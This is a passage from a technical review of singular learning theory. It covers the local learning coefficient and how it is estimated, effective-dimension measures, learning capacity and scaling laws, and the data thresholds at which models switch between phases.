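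In a regular model, the second term becomes (d/2) log n, the penalty in the *Bayesian information criterion* that statisticians use to compare models. For 700 heads in 1,000 coin flips, the misfit is 610.9 and the penalty ½ log 1,000 is 3.5, which gives 614.3 without the remainder. The exact free energy is 614.2. The same formula applies separately to different regions of parameter space, so it also describes the competition between phases. As n grows, a complex region with a lower loss can end up with a lower free energy than a simple one.

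The formula also gives the expected loss on new data. A Bayesian model's expected loss on the next example equals the expected free energy of n + 1 examples minus that of n. The term λ log n contributes λ log((n + 1)/n) to this difference, or about λ/n. With λ = 50 and n = 10,000, the model's expected loss is about 0.005 above the lowest it can reach, whereas a regular model with 200 parameters would be 0.01 above it. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, point out that any method for estimating λ therefore also estimates this excess loss. The result applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, not to those of a single trained network. The learning capacity is n² times the rate at which expected test loss falls as n grows. It tends to λ because λ/n falls at the rate λ/n².

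### A coefficient that changes with resolution

The learning coefficient describes the limit as ε goes to zero, which corresponds to infinite data. At finite n, the relevant volume is V(1/n), and the exponent may differ there. The *apparent coefficient* is the slope of log V(ε) against log ε at a particular ε.

In the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 10⁻⁴. The quadratic term dominates closer to zero, and the w⁴ term dominates farther away. If a is the largest w within the allowed excess loss, the slope of log a against the log of that excess loss is (0.01 + a²)/(0.02 + 4a²), which is near 1/4 when a is large and near 1/2 when it is small.

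| n | Allowed excess loss ε = 1/n | Largest w within ε | Apparent coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.030 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.50 |

The asymptotic λ is 1/2, but with 100 examples the quadratic term is too weak to detect, and the parameter looks like a w⁴ direction. The change is centred on n = 10,000 and spans roughly two orders of magnitude in n. The best value of w is zero throughout, so the change comes only from the finer resolution that more data provides. MacKay's count depends only on the curvature at the minimum, so it does not capture this change. With α = 1, his count is already 0.95 at 1,000 examples, whereas twice the apparent coefficient is 0.58.

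By the same idea, a large model has a separate learning coefficient for each range of precision. If V(ε) is the fraction of parameter space with excess loss below ε, then −log₂ V(ε) is the number of bits needed to pick out a setting in that region. The apparent coefficient is therefore the number of extra bits needed to halve the excess loss. Suppose one mechanism in the model takes 10 bits to specify and halves the excess loss five times, while another takes 40 bits and halves it four times. The way to reach moderate precision with the fewest bits is to use only the first mechanism, which takes 2 bits per halving. Higher precision also requires the second, which takes 10 bits per halving, so the apparent coefficient rises from 2 to 10.

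In this picture, a network's mechanisms range from efficient general rules to the memorisation of single examples, and the less efficient ones are added as the precision becomes finer. Unlike the rise in the one-parameter example, this rise involves a change of solution, because a network with the second mechanism computes a different function. But the picture assumes that mechanisms reduce the error independently, and real ones may share parts. Training also need not acquire them in order of efficiency, since it may find a small mechanism before a larger, more efficient one.

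### The local learning coefficient

Training produces one particular set of weights, which may have little to do with the volume of good settings elsewhere in parameter space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures the volume only within a small ball around a chosen minimum w*. The exponent in this ball is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). The learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest LLC among its best minima.

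Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of parameters does not alter the LLC. In the two-weight network whose best product is 1, the settings u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 both have an LLC of 1/2, although the largest Hessian eigenvalue is about fifty times larger at the second setting.

The LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a solution within a given model, which may differ from the complexity of the task. In 2023, Joar Skalse, a critic of singular learning theory, objected that it is circular to explain a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for a low LLC. Lau and colleagues agree, and give the example of a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 that outputs w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 at the simple function (w = 1) and 1/16 at the lookup table (w = 0), so this model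 is biased towards the more complicated function. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that the weights of real networks behave more like source code, but they have not shown that a low LLC implies a simple function.

### How the estimator works

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. The estimator instead perturbs the weights at random and records how much the loss rises. It draws samples from the distribution

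p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (g/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where L_n is the average training loss. The *inverse temperature* β controls how strongly the samples avoid high loss, and the *localisation strength* g (which Lau and colleagues write as γ) pulls them back towards w*.

The sampling method is *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*. It starts at w* and repeats a small step with three parts. One part moves the weights downhill on the loss, using a random batch of examples. Another moves them slightly back towards w*. The last adds Gaussian noise, which keeps them from settling. After many steps, the average loss stops rising. The experimenter discards the samples from before that point and averages the loss over the rest. The estimate is

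LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

For example, if nβ is 1,000 and the average loss is 2.05, compared with 2.00 at w*, the estimate is 50.

The formula works because the average rise in loss in each direction depends on the shape of the loss but not on its steepness. In a quadratic direction, the samples spread out until they raise the loss by 1/(2nβ) on average. In a w⁴ direction, they raise it by 1/(4nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4, the correct contributions to the learning coefficient.

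Watanabe recommends β = 1/log n. In theory, n times the average loss of the samples is about n times the loss at w* plus λ/β. With this β, the second term is λ log n and the sum estimates the free energy. At n = 10,000, β is about 0.11 and nβ is about 1,086. At a million examples, nβ is about 72,000.

### The product nβ sets the resolution

The sampling distribution depends on n and β only through their product, apart from the effect of n on the training loss. Samples typically reach excess losses of about 1/(nβ) in each direction, so the estimator measures the loss at that resolution. For 0.01w² + w⁴, perfect sampling without localisation would give an estimate of 0.37 at nβ = 10,000, close to the apparent coefficient of 0.36 at the matching ε. With β = 1/log n, nβ reaches 10,000 only when n is about 117,000. The standard estimator therefore needs more than ten times as much data as the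 posterior itself (β = 1) to show the change.

When the loss is exactly quadratic, a direction with curvature h contributes ½ × nβh/(nβh + g) to the estimate. This is half its contribution to MacKay's γ, with nβ in place of n and g in place of α. The model with 1,000 directions and curvatures of 1/i² has a true λ of 500. With g = 1, the estimator would give about 8 at nβ = 100, 73 at nβ = 10,000 and 393 at nβ = 1,000,000.

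An LLC value depends on the nβ and g used to measure it. If nβ is fixed and the LLC rises after retraining on more data, the rise suggests that the model has reached a different solution. With β = 1/log n, nβ grows with n, so the measurement also picks up finer differences in loss, and these may account for some of the rise.

### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks are the most realistic models for which mathematicians know λ. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500, in six size classes from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, with up to 40 hidden layers. They used up to a million training examples and 50,000 sampling steps per network, and kept only the last tenth of the samples. Their estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely at every size, and were about as accurate when the sampler started from weights found by gradient descent as when it started from an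 exact solution. Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler separately for each size class, and some runs diverged.

Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among a network's best minima, so strictly it was only a lower bound for the weights Lau and colleagues tested. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) constructed weights whose LLC they could calculate exactly. They used the most degenerate minima in networks of up to 100 million parameters, and more typical minima in networks of about 10,000 parameters, a limit set by the calculation. Ordinary Langevin sampling was accurate at the typical minima and underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. At the step sizes where the average error of Langevin sampling was near zero, a significant fraction of runs diverged. RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that adapts the step size to each parameter, was accurate over a wider range of step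 sizes and more often ranked networks in the right order. However, it overestimated the LLC at typical minima.

For nonlinear networks, the evidence is weaker. Furman and Lau compared the estimator with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The two agreed at every n from 100 to 100,000. This shows that small batches introduced little error, but both samplers could share other errors, and nobody knows the true value. Furman and Lau also rescaled two adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude and found that the estimate stayed the same after they adjusted each layer's step size by hand to match.

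### An asymptotic theory at finite n

The main mathematical objection is that λ is defined in the limit of infinite data, and real datasets may be far from that limit. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculated the size of the error for the loss u²v², where λ is 0.5. With nβ = 10,000 and a moderate localisation strength, even perfect sampling would give an estimate of 0.43. The error shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(nβ), so by Cai's formula, reaching 0.49 would take an nβ of about 10⁴¹.

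The theorems also assume conditions that often don't hold in practice. Watanabe proved that the estimator is unbiased in the limit of large n, but only for a bounded region and an analytic loss. ReLU networks do not satisfy this second condition, which is a form of smoothness. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that a Gaussian pull towards w* differs from a bounded region. Lau and colleagues conjecture that it gives the same coefficient under suitable conditions on g. The usual convergence proofs for Langevin sampling also fail for deep linear networks, because the gradient grows too fast far from the minimum. No theory yet explains why the sampler works as well as it does on these networks.

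One reply is to treat the estimate as a measurement at a finite nβ rather than as an approximation to the limit. With a perfect sampler, it exactly equals the rate at which the complexity part of the local free energy rises with log(nβ) at that value. This is more informative than λ about how many directions a given dataset fixes, because λ describes the limit of infinite data. This reply addresses the objection about limits but not the one about sampling errors, and it means the estimate can no longer be checked against the theoretical λ.

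### Sensitivity to sampler settings

Lau and colleagues found that step size was the most important setting. If it is too small, the sampler does not explore far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the samples become unstable and the estimate can grow without limit. If the localisation strength is very high, the pull towards w* can overwhelm the gradient of the loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports that the estimate for the same trained model changed steadily with the logarithm of the localisation strength. The paper concludes that exact comparisons with theory are difficult and that comparisons between networks require identical settings.

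The estimate can be negative if the weights are not at a minimum, since the samples may then have a lower loss than the starting point. Cai shows that a slope with no curvature produces a negative value whose size depends on the localisation strength. In five small image classifiers after one pass through their training data, the average estimate was −3,161. Cai instead estimates the LLC by multiplying the variance of the loss by (nβ)², as Imai proposed in 2019. This is half the Bayesian model dimensionality at inverse temperature β, and it doesn't require the loss at w*. But random variation between batches inflates the variance. At one checkpoint, this variation accounted for 77.5% of the total before Cai subtracted it. A slope also makes the variance positive, so neither method gives a true LLC away from a minimum.

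Researchers choose the sampler's settings in several ways. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a search for settings that reproduce the known LLC of a deep linear network. This is the most principled approach, but the best settings may differ for a nonlinear network. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which uses the same kind of sampler for a related measurement, describes a sweep over step size, localisation strength and nβ to find values that keep the sampler stable at every checkpoint. Choosing nβ this way is reasonable for comparing checkpoints, but it breaks the link with dataset size, because the resolution then depends on which values keep the sampler stable rather than on what can be detected with n examples.

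Many applications need only the order of the estimates or how they change during training, and constant settings are often enough for that. A bad setting can still go unnoticed, though. In a small transformer trained on text, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that ordinary Langevin sampling could give plausible but inaccurate values at large step sizes, where RMSProp-SGLD failed visibly.

### Bayesian sampling and gradient descent

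Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian posterior, but developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows a single path from a random starting point. The local learning coefficient (LLC) of the trained weights is well defined regardless of how training found them, if they are at a minimum. The difference between SGD and the posterior is an objection to the further claim that training, like the posterior, prefers regions with low free energy.

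The optimiser's settings affect the LLC of the trained model, even though the posterior does not depend on them. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLCs and higher test accuracy.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) offers a partial reconciliation. It models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. The LLC describes how much space is available near a point, and a second exponent describes how much of that space the weights can reach. In this model, the weights settle locally into a tempered version of the posterior, with more probability in the accessible regions. The paper's experiments support the model's prediction of slow diffusion. The derivation assumes large batches and a roughly constant LLC within the region, so it is least informative about moves between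 regions of different complexity, which are what matter for data-driven transitions.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies such moves directly. One example is the loss x⁴y², which is zero wherever x = 0 or y = 0. The LLC is 1/4 on the line x = 0 and 1/2 on the rest of the line y = 0. A heuristic calculation shows that, in the limit of small learning rates, weights starting on the line y = 0 drift randomly along it until they hit the line x = 0, and then stay there. Larsson derives similar candidate dynamics for any analytic loss, with a pull towards points with lower LLCs that grows stronger near those points. There is still no proof that training converges to these dynamics, and the analysis assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, unlike the noise in ordinary SGD. It also uses the loss on a fixed training set, whereas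 Watanabe's λ comes from the expected loss on new data.

A third approach changes the theory to fit the training procedure. Ohzeki (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, replaces the posterior with the distribution of weights that a particular algorithm produces within a fixed budget of steps. If this distribution has the form exp(−n × effective loss), up to a smooth factor, and the effective loss is analytic, then Watanabe's formula applies with a new coefficient λ_R that depends on the budget R. λ_R describes the whole collection of weights that repeated runs would reach, whereas the LLC describes one set of weights. Ohzeki presents the effective loss as a modelling assumption, not a result that holds for every algorithm, and does not test it on any networks. λ_R need not rise with the budget, because longer training can move the weights into a simpler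 region.

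## Theory of how fast effective dimension grows with data

If a model has d parameters and every one of them affects its predictions, enough data will determine them all. More data then only makes the estimates more precise, so the effective dimension levels off at d. In other models, the effective dimension keeps growing because more data always makes further combinations of parameters learnable. The theory of information growth explains why the dimension levels off in some models and how fast it grows in the others.

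### A fixed number of parameters

With n examples, the posterior for each parameter of a regular model has a width proportional to 1/√n, so the number of distinguishable values for each parameter grows as √n. Information is the logarithm of this number, so it grows as ½ log n for each parameter and as (d/2) log n for d parameters.

The formal quantity is the *mutual information* I between the parameters and the data, which measures how much the data are expected to narrow the prior. Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, gives the standard conditions under which it equals (d/2) log n plus a constant. The constant depends on the prior and the Fisher matrix. For a coin with a uniform prior it is −0.42, so 1,000 flips supply about 3.0 units of information and a million flips about 6.5. (The units are *nats*, which come from natural logarithms. One nat is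 1.44 bits.)

### Logarithmic and power-law growth

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, studied how much information the past of a data stream gives about its future. When an unknown but fixed set of parameters generates the stream, this equals the mutual information between the parameters and the past data. They found that it can stay finite, grow logarithmically or grow as a power of n, the number of past observations.

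Their demonstration used three simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, neighbouring spins interacted with a constant strength. Only the last spin helped to predict the next, so the information stayed constant as the observed stretch got longer. In the second, the strength changed at random every 400,000 spins. An observer had one number to estimate, so the information grew logarithmically. The third chain also had random interactions between distant spins, which weakened with distance. Longer stretches revealed ever weaker interactions, and the information grew as a power law.

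The information also determines the learning curve. The excess loss on the next example, compared with a predictor that knows the true parameters, is the rate at which the information grows. If I = (d/2) log n, this rate is d/(2n). If I = An^ν, with ν between 0 and 1, it is νAn^(ν−1), which falls more slowly.

Bialek and colleagues calculated one power law in full, for learning a smooth probability curve from samples without assuming a formula for it. This is roughly equivalent to drawing a histogram whose bins become narrower as the data grow. If the range of the variable equals the length scale of the smoothness, 10,000 examples support about 100 bins and a million support about 1,000. Each bin contributes half a nat, so the information is 50 nats at 10,000 examples and 500 at a million. A single parameter would contribute 4.6 and 6.9 nats, ignoring constants.

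The difference comes from how fast the volume of good parameter settings shrinks. In a model with learning coefficient λ, the volume V(ε) of settings with excess loss below ε shrinks as ε^λ, which leads to logarithmic growth. For the smooth curve, V(ε) shrinks roughly as e^(−K/ε) for some constant K, faster than any power of ε. Locating a setting with excess loss ε then takes K/ε nats, and tolerating that loss on n examples adds nε. The total is smallest at ε = √(K/n), where it equals 2√(Kn). The apparent learning coefficient at this resolution is K/ε, which grows as √n.

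The formula (d/2) log n overstates the information when the parameter count d grows with n. If a model has n^ν parameters after n examples, the formula gives growth of n^ν log n. The correct rate is n^ν, because the most recently added parameters have had little data to determine them.

A model with finitely many parameters must eventually return to logarithmic growth, but this can take a very large amount of data. Counting only the leading terms, a regular model with 1,000 parameters has more to learn than the smooth curve until n is about 400 million. Bialek and colleagues conclude that it may be better to treat a very large model as if it had unlimited parameters. Their example is a patch of visual cortex with about 5 billion synapses, which receives at most about a billion examples in ten years of waking life.

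Neither law rules out a sudden change. Bialek and colleagues describe a density proportional to e^(−sin(αx)), whose only parameter, α, can take any value up to a large maximum. With few examples, some very large α makes the curve oscillate so fast that nearly every data point falls on a crest, and this wrong value fits better than the true one. Once there are enough examples to exclude such values, the best estimate quickly moves to the true value. The information eventually grows as ½ log n, as it does for any single parameter, but when the change happens can't be inferred from that limit.

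### Turning information into a dimension

If d parameters supply about (d/2) log n nats, then dividing the information by ½ log n should recover d. Banerjee makes this the definition of an effective dimension at any n:

d_eff(n) = 2I / log n

The effective dimension converges slowly. For the coin, it is 0.88 at 1,000 flips and 0.94 at a million. An advantage of the definition is that a one-to-one change of parameters leaves the effective dimension unchanged, provided the prior changes to match. Counting tokens instead of documents multiplies n by a roughly constant factor, which does not affect the dimension's leading behaviour.

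The dimension has a simple formula when the model is linear and its prior and noise are Gaussian. Let s_j be the signal strength of direction j, meaning the variance the prior allows in that direction, as seen through the measurement, divided by the noise variance of one example. Then

d_eff(n) = Σ log(1 + n·s_j) / log n

A direction contributes almost nothing to the effective dimension when its signal strength is far below 1/n, but its contribution approaches one as n grows and 1/n falls far below that strength.

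The rate of growth therefore depends on how many directions have signal strengths above 1/n, which is determined by the *spectrum*, the list of signal strengths in decreasing order. If s_j = j^(−q), with q above 1, then n^(1/q) directions exceed 1/n. Most have only recently crossed that level, and each of these has supplied at most a few nats of information. The total information is therefore proportional to n^(1/q), and the dimension grows as n^(1/q)/log n.

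The earlier example, with curvatures of 1/i² and a prior precision of 1, has q = 2. With infinitely many directions instead of 1,000, the measures compare as follows.

| n | Hard count | MacKay's γ | Banerjee's dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 157 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,570 | 227 |

At n = 10,000, the strongest direction contributes 9.2 to the sum in the formula, and the hundred directions at or above the threshold contribute 2.2 each on average. After dividing by log n, which is also 9.2, the strongest direction counts as one dimension and the hundred count as about a quarter of a dimension each on average.

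The dimension grows much more slowly when the strengths decay exponentially. If s_j falls as e^(−c·j^p), the dimension grows as (log n)^(1/p) (Banerjee writes β for p). If each strength is a tenth of the one before, as in a very sloppy model, then p = 1. Every tenfold increase in data then brings one more direction above the threshold, but eventually adds only about half a dimension. In this example, the dimension is 2.6 at a million examples and 5.5 at a trillion.

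The prior and the measurement both shape the spectrum. In Banerjee's model of a blurred signal, the spectrum falls faster when the instrument is blurrier or the prior favours smoother signals. If both effects follow power laws, both change the growth exponent, but if the instrument weakens fine details exponentially, it alone determines the leading term of the growth.

These laws assume that the spectrum stays the same as the amount of data grows, so they describe how much of that spectrum the data can resolve. Training can change a neural network's spectrum, and the theorems do not predict how.

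### The link to ridge regression

*Ridge regression* fits a linear model with a penalty on the squared coefficients. Its *degrees of freedom* measure how flexibly the fitted values follow the data, and the formula for them is the same as MacKay's γ. Banerjee proves that they equal the rate at which 2I rises with the logarithm of the prior-to-noise ratio. In the model above, n multiplies every signal strength just as that ratio does, so 2I also rises with log n at the rate γ:

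d(2I)/d(log n) = Σ n·s_j/(1 + n·s_j) = γ(n)

MacKay's count γ therefore measures the current rate of learning, while Banerjee's dimension is the total learned so far divided by log n. At n = 10,000, the dimension in the table is only 33 although γ is 157, because γ was much smaller over most of the range of log n up to that point.

Adding examples can reduce the dimension even though it never reduces the information, because the information is divided by log n, which also grows. For example, a single parameter whose prior standard deviation is ten times the error of one measurement has a signal strength of 100. Its dimension is 2.0 at n = 100, 1.5 at 10,000 and 1.33 at a million. The first few measurements supply a lot of information, but their contribution to the dimension shrinks as log n grows. The measure is not a literal count of parameters, since one parameter can have a dimension of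 2.0.

Banerjee's dimension also averages over every truth that the prior allows, so in singular models it can fail to reflect how simple a network's particular task is. For the product of two 10 × 10 matrices, the learning coefficient λ is 50 when the correct product has full rank and 37.5 when it is zero. Matrices drawn at random from a smooth prior almost always have a full-rank product, so Banerjee's dimension tends to 100, whereas 2λ is only 75 when the correct product is zero.

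### Sample size as an inverse temperature

*On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) defines a measure that uses the expected test loss. The definition starts from the similarity between two formulas. In a physical system at temperature T, a state with energy E has a weight proportional to e^(−E/T). In a posterior, parameters with average training loss L_n over n examples have a weight proportional to the prior times e^(−n·L_n). The loss therefore corresponds to the energy, and n to 1/T. A small dataset acts like a high temperature, at which many states are occupied, while a large dataset confines the parameters near the minimum of the loss.

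A physicist can learn how many independent ways a system has to move by measuring its heat capacity, the rate at which its average energy rises with temperature. At ordinary temperatures, each independent way of moving often contributes ½, in suitable units. The average energy corresponds to the expected test loss U(n). Since T = 1/n, a small change in n changes T by −1/n² times as much, so the rate of change of U with T is

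C(n) = −n² dU/dn

The *learning capacity* C(n) tends to λ because a Bayesian model's excess test loss is about λ/n at large n. When the multiplicity m is above 1, C(n) approaches λ slowly, with a gap of about (m − 1)/log n.

At smaller n, the learning capacity is lower because the prior still determines some of the parameters. For a Gaussian mean with a Gaussian prior, LaMont and Wiggins find a capacity per parameter of

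C(n) = ½ · (n/(n + n₀))²

where n₀ is the number of examples that would carry as much information as the prior. The capacity is 0.125 when n = n₀, 0.41 at nine times n₀ and 0.49 at 99 times. The fraction in brackets is the parameter's contribution to γ, so twice the capacity is the sum of the squared contributions. For the spectrum in the table above, this gives 7.4, 78 and 785.

The capacity also depends on the true parameter values. LaMont and Wiggins simulated 100 lifetimes from a mixture of two chemical species whose decay rates and proportions were unknown. With equal amounts of each species and rates of 1 and 10, the capacity was 1.5, as expected for three parameters. When only one species was present, the capacity was 0.61, close to the ½ expected for a single parameter, because the second decay rate had no effect on the data.

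More data can also make the capacity fall to zero. Suppose a Gaussian distribution has a variance of 15 and a mean that must be a whole number. While the standard error is much larger than 1, the mean behaves like a continuous parameter and contributes ½. The standard error falls to 1 at n = 15 and to 0.1 at n = 1,500. By then the data have identified the whole number, and the mean contributes essentially zero. A low capacity can therefore mean either that a model has finished learning something or that it has not begun. The capacity can also exceed half the parameter count. For a uniform distribution with an unknown upper end, it is above ½ at every n.

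### Why repeating a dataset is not the same as adding data

The learning capacity is closely related to the Bayesian model dimensionality, which is twice the posterior variance of the log-likelihood. Suppose that the training loss at every parameter setting w were exactly equal to the expected loss L(w). The posterior would then depend on n only through the factor e^(−n·L(w)). Differentiating the average of L with respect to n gives minus its posterior variance, so

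C(n) = n² · Var(L) = Var(log-likelihood)

The capacity would be half the model dimensionality, and one posterior would be enough to measure it.

The training loss differs from the expected loss because it depends on the chance features of a particular sample. *Tempering*, which means raising the likelihood to a power β, has the same effect as repeating that sample β times, chance features included. If a fair coin gives seven heads in ten flips, tempering with β = 100 produces the posterior for 700 heads in 1,000 flips. This posterior is centred near 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.014, so the true value of 0.5 is about 14 standard deviations away. A thousand real flips would have moved the centre close to 0.5. Likewise, a model can't learn about a word from repeated copies of a text that never contains it.

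LaMont and Wiggins considered both versions of the analogy and preferred the one based on sample size. Under tempering, the quantity that corresponds to energy is no longer the loss on new examples, and only β = 1 gives an ordinary Bayesian posterior. They acknowledged that β is convenient because it varies continuously and helps samplers explore. The difference matters most when new data would lead to a different solution. Tempering shows how the loss on one dataset looks at another resolution, whereas the learning capacity can also depend on what the additional examples contain. Measuring the learning capacity requires training models at several values of n, as some experimenters have done.

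### What scaling laws imply

Developers of language models often find that test loss falls as a power of the amount of training text. For a model of fixed size, these *scaling laws* usually have the form

test loss = E + B·n^(−a)

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The slope is −aB·n^(−a−1), so the learning capacity is

C(n) = aB·n^(1−a)

If a = 1, the capacity is the constant B, as in a model with λ = B. If a is below 1, the capacity grows for as long as the law holds. In Bialek and colleagues' terms, the accumulated information then grows as the power law n^(1−a).

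The best-known fit is from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022). They trained more than 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens and reported E = 1.69, B = 410.7 and a = 0.28 for the part of the loss that depends on n. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You (2024) reconstructed data points from one of the original figures and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Their own fit gave E = 1.82, B = 2,085 and a = 0.3658. The capacities below are calculated from the two formulas, not measured on any model.

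| Training tokens n | C(n), original fit | C(n), re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.8 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 100 billion | 9.6 billion | 7.2 billion |
| 1 trillion | 50 billion | 31 billion |
| 10 trillion | 263 billion | 134 billion |

The two fits agree at about 4 billion tokens but differ by a factor of two at 10 trillion, well outside the range of the original experiments. Tenfold more data multiplies the capacity by 5.2 in one fit and 4.3 in the other. Even rounding the exponent affects the estimate, since a reported 0.28 could be anywhere between 0.275 and 0.285. With B unchanged, the capacity at a trillion tokens is 57 billion for an exponent of 0.275 and 45 billion for 0.285.

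Much of the uncertainty comes from E, which nobody can observe directly. The capacity equals a × n × (test loss − E), with the effect of model size removed. Two curves can pass close to the same losses and still imply different amounts left to learn. At 100 billion tokens, the shortage of data accounts for 0.34 nats per token in the original fit but only 0.20 in the re-fit.

The results also cannot be read as numbers of determined parameters. A model with a billion parameters has a λ of at most 0.5 billion, yet both formulas give it a capacity of more than 7 billion at 100 billion tokens. A Bayesian learner with a fixed number of parameters could not follow such a law indefinitely. The likely explanation is that these models were trained for roughly one pass over their data, so a larger n also meant more training steps, and part of the fall in loss came from further optimisation. If developers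 enlarge the model along with the dataset, the larger model also reduces the loss, an effect that the formula for a fixed size leaves out.

The robust conclusion is qualitative. Both exponents are far below 1, so the capacity was still growing over the range of the experiments and showed no sign of levelling off. Bialek and colleagues had noted earlier hints that language is in the power-law class. Hilberg reanalysed Claude Shannon's experiments on guessing the next letter of a text and found a component of the information that grew roughly as the square root of the text's length. That exponent describes how much a longer passage helps a reader who already knows the language, so it need not match the exponent for a model learning from more text. A smooth power law also does not show how any single structure is learned, since it can be the sum of many separate skills.

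### The most informative prior for finite data

The measures so far take the prior as given. Mattingly and colleagues instead looked for the prior that maximises the mutual information for a particular amount of data, which is the prior under which we expect to learn the most from an experiment. This prior favours simpler models when data are scarce.

For a single coin flip, the best prior puts half its weight on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that always lands tails. The flip reveals which coin it is and so provides one bit, the most that any single flip can. Adding a coin with a bias of 0.6 would make the prior worse, because one flip could hardly distinguish it from the other two. With more flips, the best prior also includes intermediate biases. It almost always puts its weight on a finite set of points, which become more numerous and closer together as data increase.

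When a model has several parameters, the points of the best prior first appear at the model's edges, where one or more parameters take an extreme value or two become equal. Mattingly and colleagues studied a signal made of two decaying exponentials in equal amounts, measured at two times. When the noise was large, the best prior had only two points, one with both decay rates zero and one with both infinite. As the noise fell, points appeared along the edge where the two rates are equal and the model has only one parameter. They then appeared along the other edges and finally in the two-dimensional interior. Repeating the experiment has the same effect as reducing the noise.

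They defined the effective dimension as the average dimension of the places where the prior puts its weight. If half the weight were at corners, which have dimension 0, and half along edges, which have dimension 1, the effective dimension would be 0.5. In the two-exponential model, the effective dimension rose smoothly from 0 to 2 as the data improved. Going from one relevant parameter to two took roughly 50 times as many repetitions, which they compared to the difference between a week's data and a year's.

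With unlimited data, the best prior approaches the *Jeffreys prior*, a standard choice that spreads its weight evenly over the volume of distinguishable predictions. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021) show in *Information geometry of multiparameter models* that this prior can work badly when data are limited. They fitted sums of exponentials to measurements at 26 times. The Jeffreys prior performed well with three decay rates, but with 26 its posterior was centred 20 standard deviations from the data. The prior depended on volume in directions far too narrow to measure, which pushed its weight away from the simpler models at the edges. Justifying its use would have required repeating the measurements more times than there are seconds in the age of the universe.

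The finite-data prior has drawbacks. It depends on n, so an analyst who collects more data must choose a new prior instead of updating the old posterior. It also consists of isolated points, which will usually exclude the exact truth. Quinn and colleagues reply that along a well-measured direction, this is no worse than rounding a number to a sensible precision. They add that along a poorly measured direction, fixing a parameter at an extreme is what scientists do whenever they ignore an effect too small to detect. The points are also hard to compute for large models, so Quinn and colleagues propose a smoother alternative that still puts extra weight on the edges. In their examples, it captured nearly as much information.

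The result describes the model that a given amount of data can support, not the one that training produces. Mattingly and colleagues considered only models without exact redundancy, and neural networks are not initialised from this kind of prior. A trained network might still move from simpler to more complex solutions as n grows, but its own free energy or the optimiser's dynamics would have to cause this.

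## Solvable models in which a structure appears at a threshold amount of data

Free energy can cause one kind of solution to replace another in a network as the number of examples grows. Each kind occupies its own region of parameter space, called a *phase*, with its own lowest loss and learning coefficient λ. For a few small models, researchers have calculated the number of examples at which this replacement happens and compared the result with sampling or training.

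### Two phases in competition

Suppose phase A is simple and predicts poorly, while phase B is complex and predicts well. By Watanabe's formula, a phase with loss L and learning coefficient λ has a free energy of about nL + λ log n, and the posterior favours the phase with the lower value. Phase B therefore takes over when its advantage in loss, added up over n examples, outweighs the cost of its extra complexity:

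n(L_A − L_B) = (λ_B − λ_A) log n

The left side grows in proportion to n and the right side only logarithmically, so B is always favored once n is large enough. The n at which the two sides are equal is the *critical sample size* n*.

If the losses differ by 0.01 and the learning coefficients by 5, then n*/log n* = 500, which gives an n* of about 4,170. Both sides of the equation are then about 41.7. Halving the loss difference raises n* to about 9,120, and so does doubling the difference in λ. (The equation also has a solution near n = 1, where the free energy formula does not apply.)

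The ratio of the two phases' posterior probabilities is e raised to the difference between their free energies, so the switch is fast but not instantaneous. In this example, A is ten times as probable as B at about 3,900 examples, and B is ten times as probable as A at about 4,430. With only 2,000 examples, B's probability is about one in 66 million, even though its best parameters would predict better than A's.

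The calculation assumes exact Bayesian inference, in which the posterior can move between regions no matter how far apart they are. It also assumes that n is large enough for the free energy formula to hold, and ignores lower-order terms, including the effect of the prior. If the prior were about 20 times less dense around B's best parameters than around A's, this would add 3 to B's free energy and raise n* to about 4,510.

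The equation also uses expected losses, whereas the posterior depends on the losses on one dataset. If B matches the true distribution and A comes close to it, B's total advantage of 41.7 has a standard deviation of about 9 across datasets, which is enough to move the switch by roughly 1,000 examples in either direction.

### Polygons in a toy model of superposition

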